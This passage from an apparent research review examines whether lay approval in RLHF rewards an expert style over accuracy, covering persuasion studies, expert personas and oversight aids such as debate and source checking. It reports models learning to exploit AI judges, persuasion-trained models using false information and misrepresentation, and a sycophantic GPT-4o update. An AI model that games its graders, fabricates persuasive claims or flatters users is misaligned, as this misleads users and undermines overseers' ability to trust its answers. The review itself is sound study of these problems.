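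Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about what RLHF does by default, but better evidence about what happens when the reward depends on how convincing an argument is and not on whether the answer is correct. Non-expert overseers may produce such a reward on questions far beyond their knowledge, where their votes are almost unrelated to correctness. But a current model can often answer such questions correctly, while the model in this experiment usually had no way to work out the answer.

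The raters also differed from non-expert overseers in that their main obstacle was time. They could have found the answers in the passage or by testing the program more thoroughly. With an hour for each answer, they might have caught many of the invented quotations, but a layperson judging a medical answer might gain less from extra time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they did not test the effect of extra time.

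The models were also small, and it isn't obvious which way size would change the result. A larger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions, but its arguments for the wrong answers it does give may be more convincing.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

A much larger set of experiments rewarded changes of opinion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

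The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. Second, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Like RLHF, this second method favors replies that a reward model scores highly, but it leaves the language model unchanged.

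An AI system with web search then checked the models' factual claims. Its accuracy scores correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (0.84). The table shows changes in percentage points. The asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

| Comparison | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, reward model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
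| Llama models, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3* | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Selection by the reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama from about 6 points to 9 and slightly lowered its accuracy. The larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed. That drop may be unrelated to training on approval.

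Persuasive models made more factual claims per conversation. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with those instructions, only 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly 7, were inaccurate. The average was under 6 claims, of which 16%, or about 1, were inaccurate.

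The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The models apparently ran short of accurate material as they added claims, and people found the extra claims persuasive whether or not they were true. A reader can notice that a reply makes many factual claims without checking any of them, much as voters in Search Arena could notice citations without checking them.

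These experiments don't measure approval of wrong answers. People can move towards a political position without judging the argument for it correct, and most political issues have no answer key. The researchers also assigned the positions that the models argued for, while Wen and colleagues' reading model chose which answer to defend.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

Wen and colleagues had human raters judge answers from before and after RLHF. Nobody appears to have repeated that full comparison on a current model. Palod and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but they varied the explanation rather than the training.

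*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared what Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters claimed before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. It counted positive claims that the facts did not support. Such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. These figures do not measure how many people would have believed the claims.

Several experiments in 2026 replaced the human rater with an AI judge, which is cheaper and lets researchers repeat the training many times. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from the approval of a larger model. The judge accepted one fluent answer that ended with 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the total is 41. Accuracy showed no clear gain when the judge's approval was the reward, but it rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct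 answers instead. This resembles Wen and colleagues' control run. An even smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge.

A more capable judge may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with judges that don't reason before scoring learned to exploit those judges. Models trained with judges that do reason also got better scores from a stronger judge. But that stronger judge was another AI model, so the models might have found a style that both judges score highly.

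In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge, like a non-expert overseer, was weaker than the model it supervised. The judge could solve only about 66% of the problems itself, and the trained model soon did better. The researchers tracked whether the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training, which is close to what Wen and colleagues measured in people. Training the model to debate reduced this decline.

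The 2026 experiment that comes closest to rewarding an authoritative tone, reported in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used moral arguments. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to tell people firmly what they ought to do and became more decisive, but its moral judgement did not improve. The same style might not appeal to human raters. On arguments written by people, the AI judge's overall preference matched its preference for rhetoric more often than its preference on any other criterion, yet its preference for rhetoric was the weakest predictor of what people preferred.

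Scepticism alone may not protect a rater. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to persuade a larger AI model. The trained models increasingly used false information and misrepresentation, especially when the larger model was harder to convince. If people had the same effect, a rater who asks for evidence but can't check it might encourage a model to invent more. That is still a guess, since an AI model was both the audience and the judge of which tactics counted as misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that instructing a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive to people.

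## Does sounding like an expert make a model more accurate?

An expert persona is a way of answering that presents the model as a specialist through its role, vocabulary, tone and format. A user or developer can ask for one in the prompt, such as "You are an expert economist", and it lasts only as long as that instruction does. A developer can also train a persona into the model, so that it appears without anyone asking. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots* explains that developers train commercial chatbots to adopt the persona of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and that role prompts can push them out of it.

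A model has specialist competence if it gets a specialist's questions right, whether or not it sounds like an expert. Most experiments test personas by adding a sentence to the prompt, because this costs far less than retraining a model. These experiments show what happens when a model sounds more like an expert but its knowledge stays the same.

### Role prompts and questions with known answers

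Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, with and without one of 162 roles. No role did significantly better than having no role, and some did worse. A role that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, beat one that didn't by only about 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy considerably, as would be expected from 162 attempts at a question with four options. The researchers' attempts to pick the best role in advance did little better than choosing at random.

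Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six models with personas of three lengths. On one benchmark, an AI judge marked answers out of 10 in eight categories of open-ended task, such as writing and reasoning. The long expert personas raised scores in five categories, by as much as 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, but lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest one and 66.3% with the longest.

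In one example, the model had to work out how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, it reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, totals less than 3, so the chance is 35/36. With a mathematics persona, it wrote that "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" total less than 3. The judge gave the correct answer a score of 9 and the incorrect one a score of 1.5.

The judge's other marks are weaker evidence of accuracy. On a task to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback, the persona gained two points with a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list. Hu and colleagues say the science persona added no knowledge but produced a format closer to what the judge expected.

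The main figures also seem to describe one model, Qwen2.5-7B, better than they describe the six models as a group. The table gives detailed results for five of the models. The two whose names begin with R1 had learned to imitate a larger model's step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Knowledge test, no persona | Knowledge test, matched expert | Open-ended score, no persona | Open-ended score, matched expert |
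|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

The persona lowered knowledge accuracy in all five models, by 1 to 22 points. Llama had the largest drop, but it may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form and probably didn't lose knowledge. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The gains on open-ended tasks are less consistent, since the matched personas lowered Mistral's score in every category.

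On the open-ended tasks, however, almost any persona raised the reasoning models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. Hu and colleagues think the extra text prompted more of the reasoning these models had been trained to do. If so, the persona's expertise contributed little to the higher scores.

All of these models are small. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested five models, also small, and found that role-play prompts lowered accuracy on all three sets of clinical questions.

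### When do personas help?

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found more favourable results across nine open models and 27 tasks with known answers. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved in 37% of tasks when the persona was fairly specific, such as an expert in ancient history rather than in history. But with very narrow personas, Gemma-2-27b got significantly worse in 22% of tasks and improved in half as many.

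The specific personas, which another AI model wrote after seeing each question, worked best on average. A persona such as "expert in Minoan civilization" may have helped partly by pointing to the topic. Fixed personas, such as an expert in biology for every biology question, did not clearly improve accuracy. Telling the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 percentage points. A fall in accuracy under an expert persona may therefore have little to do with expertise.

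Giving a model a medical persona can make it more accurate in one setting and less accurate in another. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models on deciding whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Emergency doctor and nurse personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases.

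The same personas made the models choose "emergency" more often. That will make a model get more emergencies right and more mild cases wrong, even if it is no better at judging either. The personas seem to have changed how cautious the models were more than how well they judged cases. A family doctor persona might have done better on the mild cases, but the researchers did not try one.

### Deeper answers that are harder to read

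Users mostly ask open-ended questions, where a persona can change the answer more. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 such questions with and without expert roles. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

| | No role | General expert | Closely matched specialist |
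|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |

The specialist roles made answers seem more expert and harder to read but barely changed their accuracy. Answers given in these roles were slightly better overall on requests for advice, where caution is useful, and worse on requests for explanations. The questions had no answer key, so the accuracy scores are only the judge's opinion, and a judge that could not spot specialist errors would also have reported no change.

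Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real requests in which a user had assigned the model a role, and on the same requests with the role removed. Assigning a role raised expert depth, as scored by AI judges, by 8 to 20 points out of 100 in six models, but hardly at all in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether it made answers more correct depended on which AI model judged them, so the experiment does not settle the effect on accuracy.

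Every model broke simple rules in the requests, such as a fixed number of sentences or a word to avoid, more often with a persona. This effect was clear because a program could measure it. The share of answers that followed all the rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A layperson could notice many of these failures.

Unsupported details are harder to notice. Ji and colleagues examined 321 persona answers from the largest Qwen model that stated specifics without support. About a third of these failures were statistics, and a quarter were names, such as those of people or organisations. Such details also signal expertise, but the personas made them only slightly more common, apparently because the answers said more. Nobody checked whether the details were false.

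### When the persona is trained in

RLHF would make a persona part of the model, rather than a prompt that can be removed. An experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to this than prompting does. Each model answered questions with and without an expert persona, then judged its own answers in pairs. The researchers kept the persona answers that won and trained the model to produce similar answers without the prompt.

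With this persona training applied to every question, accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 71.7% to 67.4% in Qwen and from 53.1% to 51.8% in R1-Llama. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points in the other three models. Average scores on the open-ended tasks rose slightly in two models and fell in three. Persona training therefore added no knowledge, though it did not reliably reduce it.

In this procedure, as in RLHF, approval decided which answers the model learned from. But here the model itself gave the approval, and every persona was included by design. With human votes, a persona would have to emerge because raters preferred it.

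### Does lay approval lead to empty expertise?

The main hypothesis on this subject is that lay raters reward an expert style, that training on their votes makes models use this style more, and that the style either doesn't affect accuracy or reduces it. Researchers have tested parts of each claim.

| Claim | What researchers have measured | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters reward expert style | Votes favour length, formatting and citations; people give confident wording too much credit for accuracy; most reject jargon that replaces plain words | Direct for single features, missing for a whole persona |
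| Training increases the style | Reward models that favoured lists and bold text produced models that used more of both | Direct for formatting, indirect for an expert persona |
| The style adds no accuracy or costs some | Role prompts give mixed results, with few consistent gains; training in a persona left knowledge unchanged or lower | Direct for prompts, limited for deliberately trained personas, missing for personas learned from lay votes |

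The claim about raters is the weakest. An expert persona combines features people like with others they dislike, and most of the persona experiments used AI judges. Abdullahi and colleagues did ask three clinicians to compare answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical persona 77.5% of the time on safety and 59.2% on reasoning. But they were specialists who had co-written the paper, and they had little confidence in most of their verdicts on reasoning. The persona might impress laypeople more, or they might prefer the answer they could understand.

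The evidence for the three claims also concerns different features of style. The argument requires a single style that non-experts prefer, that becomes more common in training, and that doesn't improve accuracy. Training on non-experts' votes might instead make a model's answers longer, friendlier and better formatted without making them sound like a specialist's.

To test how lay ratings affect a model's style and accuracy, researchers could train two matched copies of a model, one on lay ratings and one on specialists' ratings of the same answers, then compare them. The persona experiments described here did not do this, and neither did Wen and colleagues, who compared training on stand-ins for approval with training on correctness.

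### Could expert language bring out better knowledge?

The best argument against the hypothesis is that expert style and correct content occur together in the text models learn from. A page that discusses likelihood ratios is probably more reliable about medical tests than a random forum post. A language model learns to continue text to fit what came before, so once it starts writing like a specialist, it may also write what a specialist would write. Lay raters who reward the style would then make the model more accurate, even though they can't check its answers.

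Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a mechanism of this kind. They suggest that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style, which let a model group them together. To test whether a model could learn to draw on that group, they trained one on truthful answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. On unrelated questions, its share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%, according to human judges. The training could not have taught it those facts, so it may have known more than it had been saying. (Many of the questions rest on a false assumption, so learning to answer "no" could explain part of the gain.)

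This training rewarded truth, however, so it does not show that rewarding formality would have worked. Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny models on arithmetic from invented sources, some of which used the wrong meaning for a symbol, such as subtraction instead of addition. The models could extend a source's truthfulness to new symbols only when some sources were reliable across symbols. Expert language should likewise help only where the people who use it are usually right. On the virus question, physicians did not score significantly better than students, so imitating a physician might reproduce the common mistake.

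Labels that identify a text's source can help a model use what it knows if it has learned to use such labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a small model on documents that each began with the address of the source website. Putting a trivia site's address before common-sense questions raised the model's accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%. But when a model trained without the addresses was given a made-up address suited to each of ten tasks, it gained only 0.1 points on average. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with source labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones.

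The wording of a question can matter more. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patient voices. Twelve open models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate when the patient told the story. In one case, the clinical statement that the patient had no hallucinations became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in a patient's voice. Most models then chose a form of dementia that typically causes hallucinations.

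When 11 of the models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary, their accuracy on these cases rose by 3.9 points. This fits the idea that professional language helps a model use what it knows. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long and contained extra details, and rewriting removed some of these distractions. Singh and colleagues don't claim that the voice alone caused the gap. They also varied how the problem was presented to the model, whereas lay raters would reward how the model presents its answer.

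Ji and colleagues give a more relevant example. A user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model warned that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, because the brain may swell. Without the persona, it omitted this warning, although it evidently had the information.

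If sounding like an expert regularly made a model more accurate, expert personas should raise accuracy on questions with known answers, and mostly they don't. The gains from very specific personas are the best evidence that they sometimes can. But multiple-choice tests may not test the idea fairly, because a model that replies with a single letter can't write like an expert. The open-ended experiments let models do so, but relied on AI judges to decide whether the answers were right.

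## What helps a non-expert check an answer?

An expert style is a poor guide to accuracy, so non-expert overseers need other help. They could read sources, question the model, or hear a second AI argue against the first. Research on scalable oversight (methods that let people judge AI systems that know more than they do) tests such aids. The easy alternative to any aid is to defer to the model, which makes the overseer as accurate as the model but catches none of its mistakes.

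An aid that does no better than deference overall could still be useful if it helps people reject wrong answers. Researchers therefore need to report both overall accuracy and how many wrong answers people approve.

### Questioning the model and searching the web

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy of simply deferring to a chatbot. In the first, 192 people in Britain each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own they got 55% right. They then discussed each question with a chatbot, typically for about seven minutes, without looking anything up. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. They had chosen the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four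 correctly.

Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the chat. They got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the 75% they would have got by deferring. Those who only chatted got 69%, which was significantly worse.

Each of the 192 people had one question that the chatbot had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the chat, so people may have just gone along with it. But people also got about 18% of the other questions wrong, all of which they would have got right by deferring to the chatbot.

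Reading both arguments seemed to help with the chatbot's mistakes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also warn that looking for contradictions will not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions in similar fields. For each one, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received six AI-written suggestions about what to look up. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the first suggestion was to find the exact meaning of a word that appeared in only one of the two options.

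People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by simply accepting GPT-4's answers. Doing their own research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong, though confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what people already believe. Many participants treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

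Specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Bonuses for correct answers did not remove the bias either. The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for almost every correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong ones.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but the result makes it worth testing whether raters should do their research before seeing the model's answer.

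### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. They suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model helped.

Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the transcripts and found that on a test of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew on their own and deferred to the model on the rest.

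A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest could do better than either would alone. Suppose there are 100 two-choice questions, and the person knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 80, getting 60 right in total. The model gets 70 right, made up of 10 of the 20 that the person knows and 60 of the other 80. If the person answers those 20 and defers on the rest, the pair gets 80 right. The person has corrected 10 mistakes without evaluating any of the model's reasoning. If a later model also knows those 20 answers and does as well as before on the other 80, it will get 80 right alone, and the person will add nothing.

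The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. Even if they did, that wouldn't explain the other half of the 2022 results. On questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full, they would have known few answers themselves, and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

### One adviser or two?

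In an oversight method called consultancy, an AI argues for one answer and a human judge questions it before deciding. Researchers usually assign the AI a side at random, so a judge who always defers to it is right half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chooses, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the AI is.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. On the virus question, an opponent could point out that the 97.6% answer ignores how rare the virus is, which a layperson might not think to ask about.

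Early results on debate were mixed, according to the review of past work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting. But Recchia and colleagues report that in Khan's consultancy tests, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

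Two newer experiments tested people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference material, and the judges could question them. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser and about 100 people in each condition. Each person saw only one debate or consultation. The table shows how many judgements were correct.

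| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but consultancy did not. The 2026 comparison is less clear because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. The groups finished 9 points apart, which could be due to chance with so few people. In the 2025 experiment, debate clearly outperformed consultancy among people with mainstream views but not among sceptics. Debate mainly protected the mainstream group from bad arguments. They gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultations.

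Neither experiment shows that debate beats deference. Based on the results Rahman and colleagues report, people ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 72%, slightly above the 70% they reached with debate but below the 75% they would have got by always deferring.

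The gap is wider in the 2026 experiment, where people who read debates answered 58% of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the same questions correctly before seeing any debate, so people would have done far better by accepting its answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

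Combining judgements helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote among several people who had read a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone, so a developer could give their votes more weight.

### Sources, passages and explanations

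A simpler aid is to show people what an answer is based on. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.

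| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but their accuracy was still barely above the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had kept only those that most people got wrong unaided.

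Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so a careful reader could often have found the mistake. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. Simple arithmetic would have exposed this mistake, but contradictions only help people who check for them. People accepted 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones.

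People do much better when a short text contains the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw only another AI's explanation. The last column of the table follows from the two before it and the 30% error rate.

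| What people saw | Seconds per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

All three groups beat the 70% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Their scores did not differ significantly, so a developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed a difference in their errors. People with the AI explanation missed more than twice as many mistakes as those with the article, but made up for it by rejecting very few right answers.

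The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the explaining AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, which made its support sound more independent than it was. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped more.

People also look at evidence more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Participants could open two documents behind each verdict with a click, in the same window. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By comparison, people in the 2025 experiment clicked on a source in about a quarter of the tasks that offered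 one.

People used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, so they could distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. But everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the documents helped. Deciding to do more research is also easier than identifying the right answer.

Some people relied on the AI's explanation instead of reading all the evidence. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Explanations did not lead people to accept more wrong verdicts in this experiment, perhaps because many still checked the documents. Warren and colleagues hid where the documents came from, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of a reputable source, so people can rely on surface cues in the evidence as well as in the answer.

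### Do people prefer the advice that helps them most?

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) used eight styles of advice to test whether people like the aids that make them more accurate. If they do, developers could choose aids by asking users. In the study, 98 people judged 40 claims as true or false. After a first guess, they could ask for advice, and they learned the right answer after their final choice. At the end, they ranked the styles.

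| Style of advice | Significant gain in accuracy? | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| States the key fact directly | Yes | Middle |
| Reasons step by step | Yes | Middle |
| Adds absurd details to the facts | Yes | Not high |
| Removes or distorts a key detail | Yes | Middle |
| Tries to mislead | Yes | Near the bottom |
| Surrounds the fact with distracting context | No | Top |
| Suggests competing interpretations | No | Near the bottom |
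| Asks a probing question | No | Middle |

The advice style people liked best raised their accuracy by about 10 points, which was not statistically significant, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by about 22. People described their favourite style as quick and uncomplicated. They became more confident after advice in every style, including those that didn't make them more accurate. Probing questions took people about 18 seconds longer per claim than direct advice and brought no improvement.

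The experiment is too small to rank the styles reliably. Each style had only five claims, written by hand, and the claims differed between styles. The styles also revealed different amounts of information. Advice about noble gases called them generous and high-class but also correctly described them as odourless and slow to react, so its facts may have helped more than its absurdity. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, the probing question was only how Nike and ASICS were connected, which would give little help to a person who didn't know that Knight had co-founded Nike.

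### When does each aid work?

Source material helps most when it answers the question in words the rater understands. People needed less than a minute to compare a detail with a news article, but 20 minutes on the web was often not enough for a question about surgery or the law of evidence. More time is therefore useful only if the rater can find and understand the relevant source. A rater with three minutes per answer would have time to read a few selected paragraphs but not to do legal research.

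How the system selects those paragraphs also matters. Irons and colleagues searched for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer. This works well when the answer contradicts the source, because those paragraphs probably contain the correct detail. It may fail when the answer leaves something out. For the wrong answer to the virus question, this search would probably return paragraphs on likelihood ratios, which would confirm the formula but omit prevalence.

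An opposing argument can supply what the answer leaves out if the opponent knows about it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. The judge must also be able to follow the objection. A layperson could probably follow one about how rare the virus is, but if the objection is another technical claim, the layperson again has two experts who disagree. Mock jurors improved only modestly even when a lawyer pointed out the flaws in a weak study.

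Questioning a model works best when the model contradicts itself or the rater already knows part of the subject, and both become less likely as models improve. An explanation is useful if the rater can compare it with something else, such as a passage, a calculation or an opposing case. Otherwise, it mostly gives the rater another reason to agree.

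## Would expert graders, AI graders or automatic tests solve the problem?

A developer can replace lay raters instead of helping them check answers. The replacement can be specialists, another AI model, or a program that compares each answer with a known result. Laboratories already use all three, but they publish little about how much weight they give each one.

### Who grades answers at the laboratories?

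Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models as a focus of training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes using programs to check code, logic puzzles and instruction following, and AI models to check answers in science and mathematics. For tasks that nobody can verify, a reward model trained on preference pairs compares each response with a fixed reference. An AI judge grades research reports against a list of criteria.

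Ordinary people's approval still influences how models are trained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to an update of GPT-4o. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company withdrew the update within days. The problem was flattery rather than expert style, but lay approval probably helped make a commercial model worse.

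Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents about their own 2026 models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers help with. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes data created by vendors and "experienced professionals", data generated by other models, and conversations from users who have not opted out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but its training section does not explain who or what does the grading. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from non-experts' votes.

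### Do experts agree with one another?

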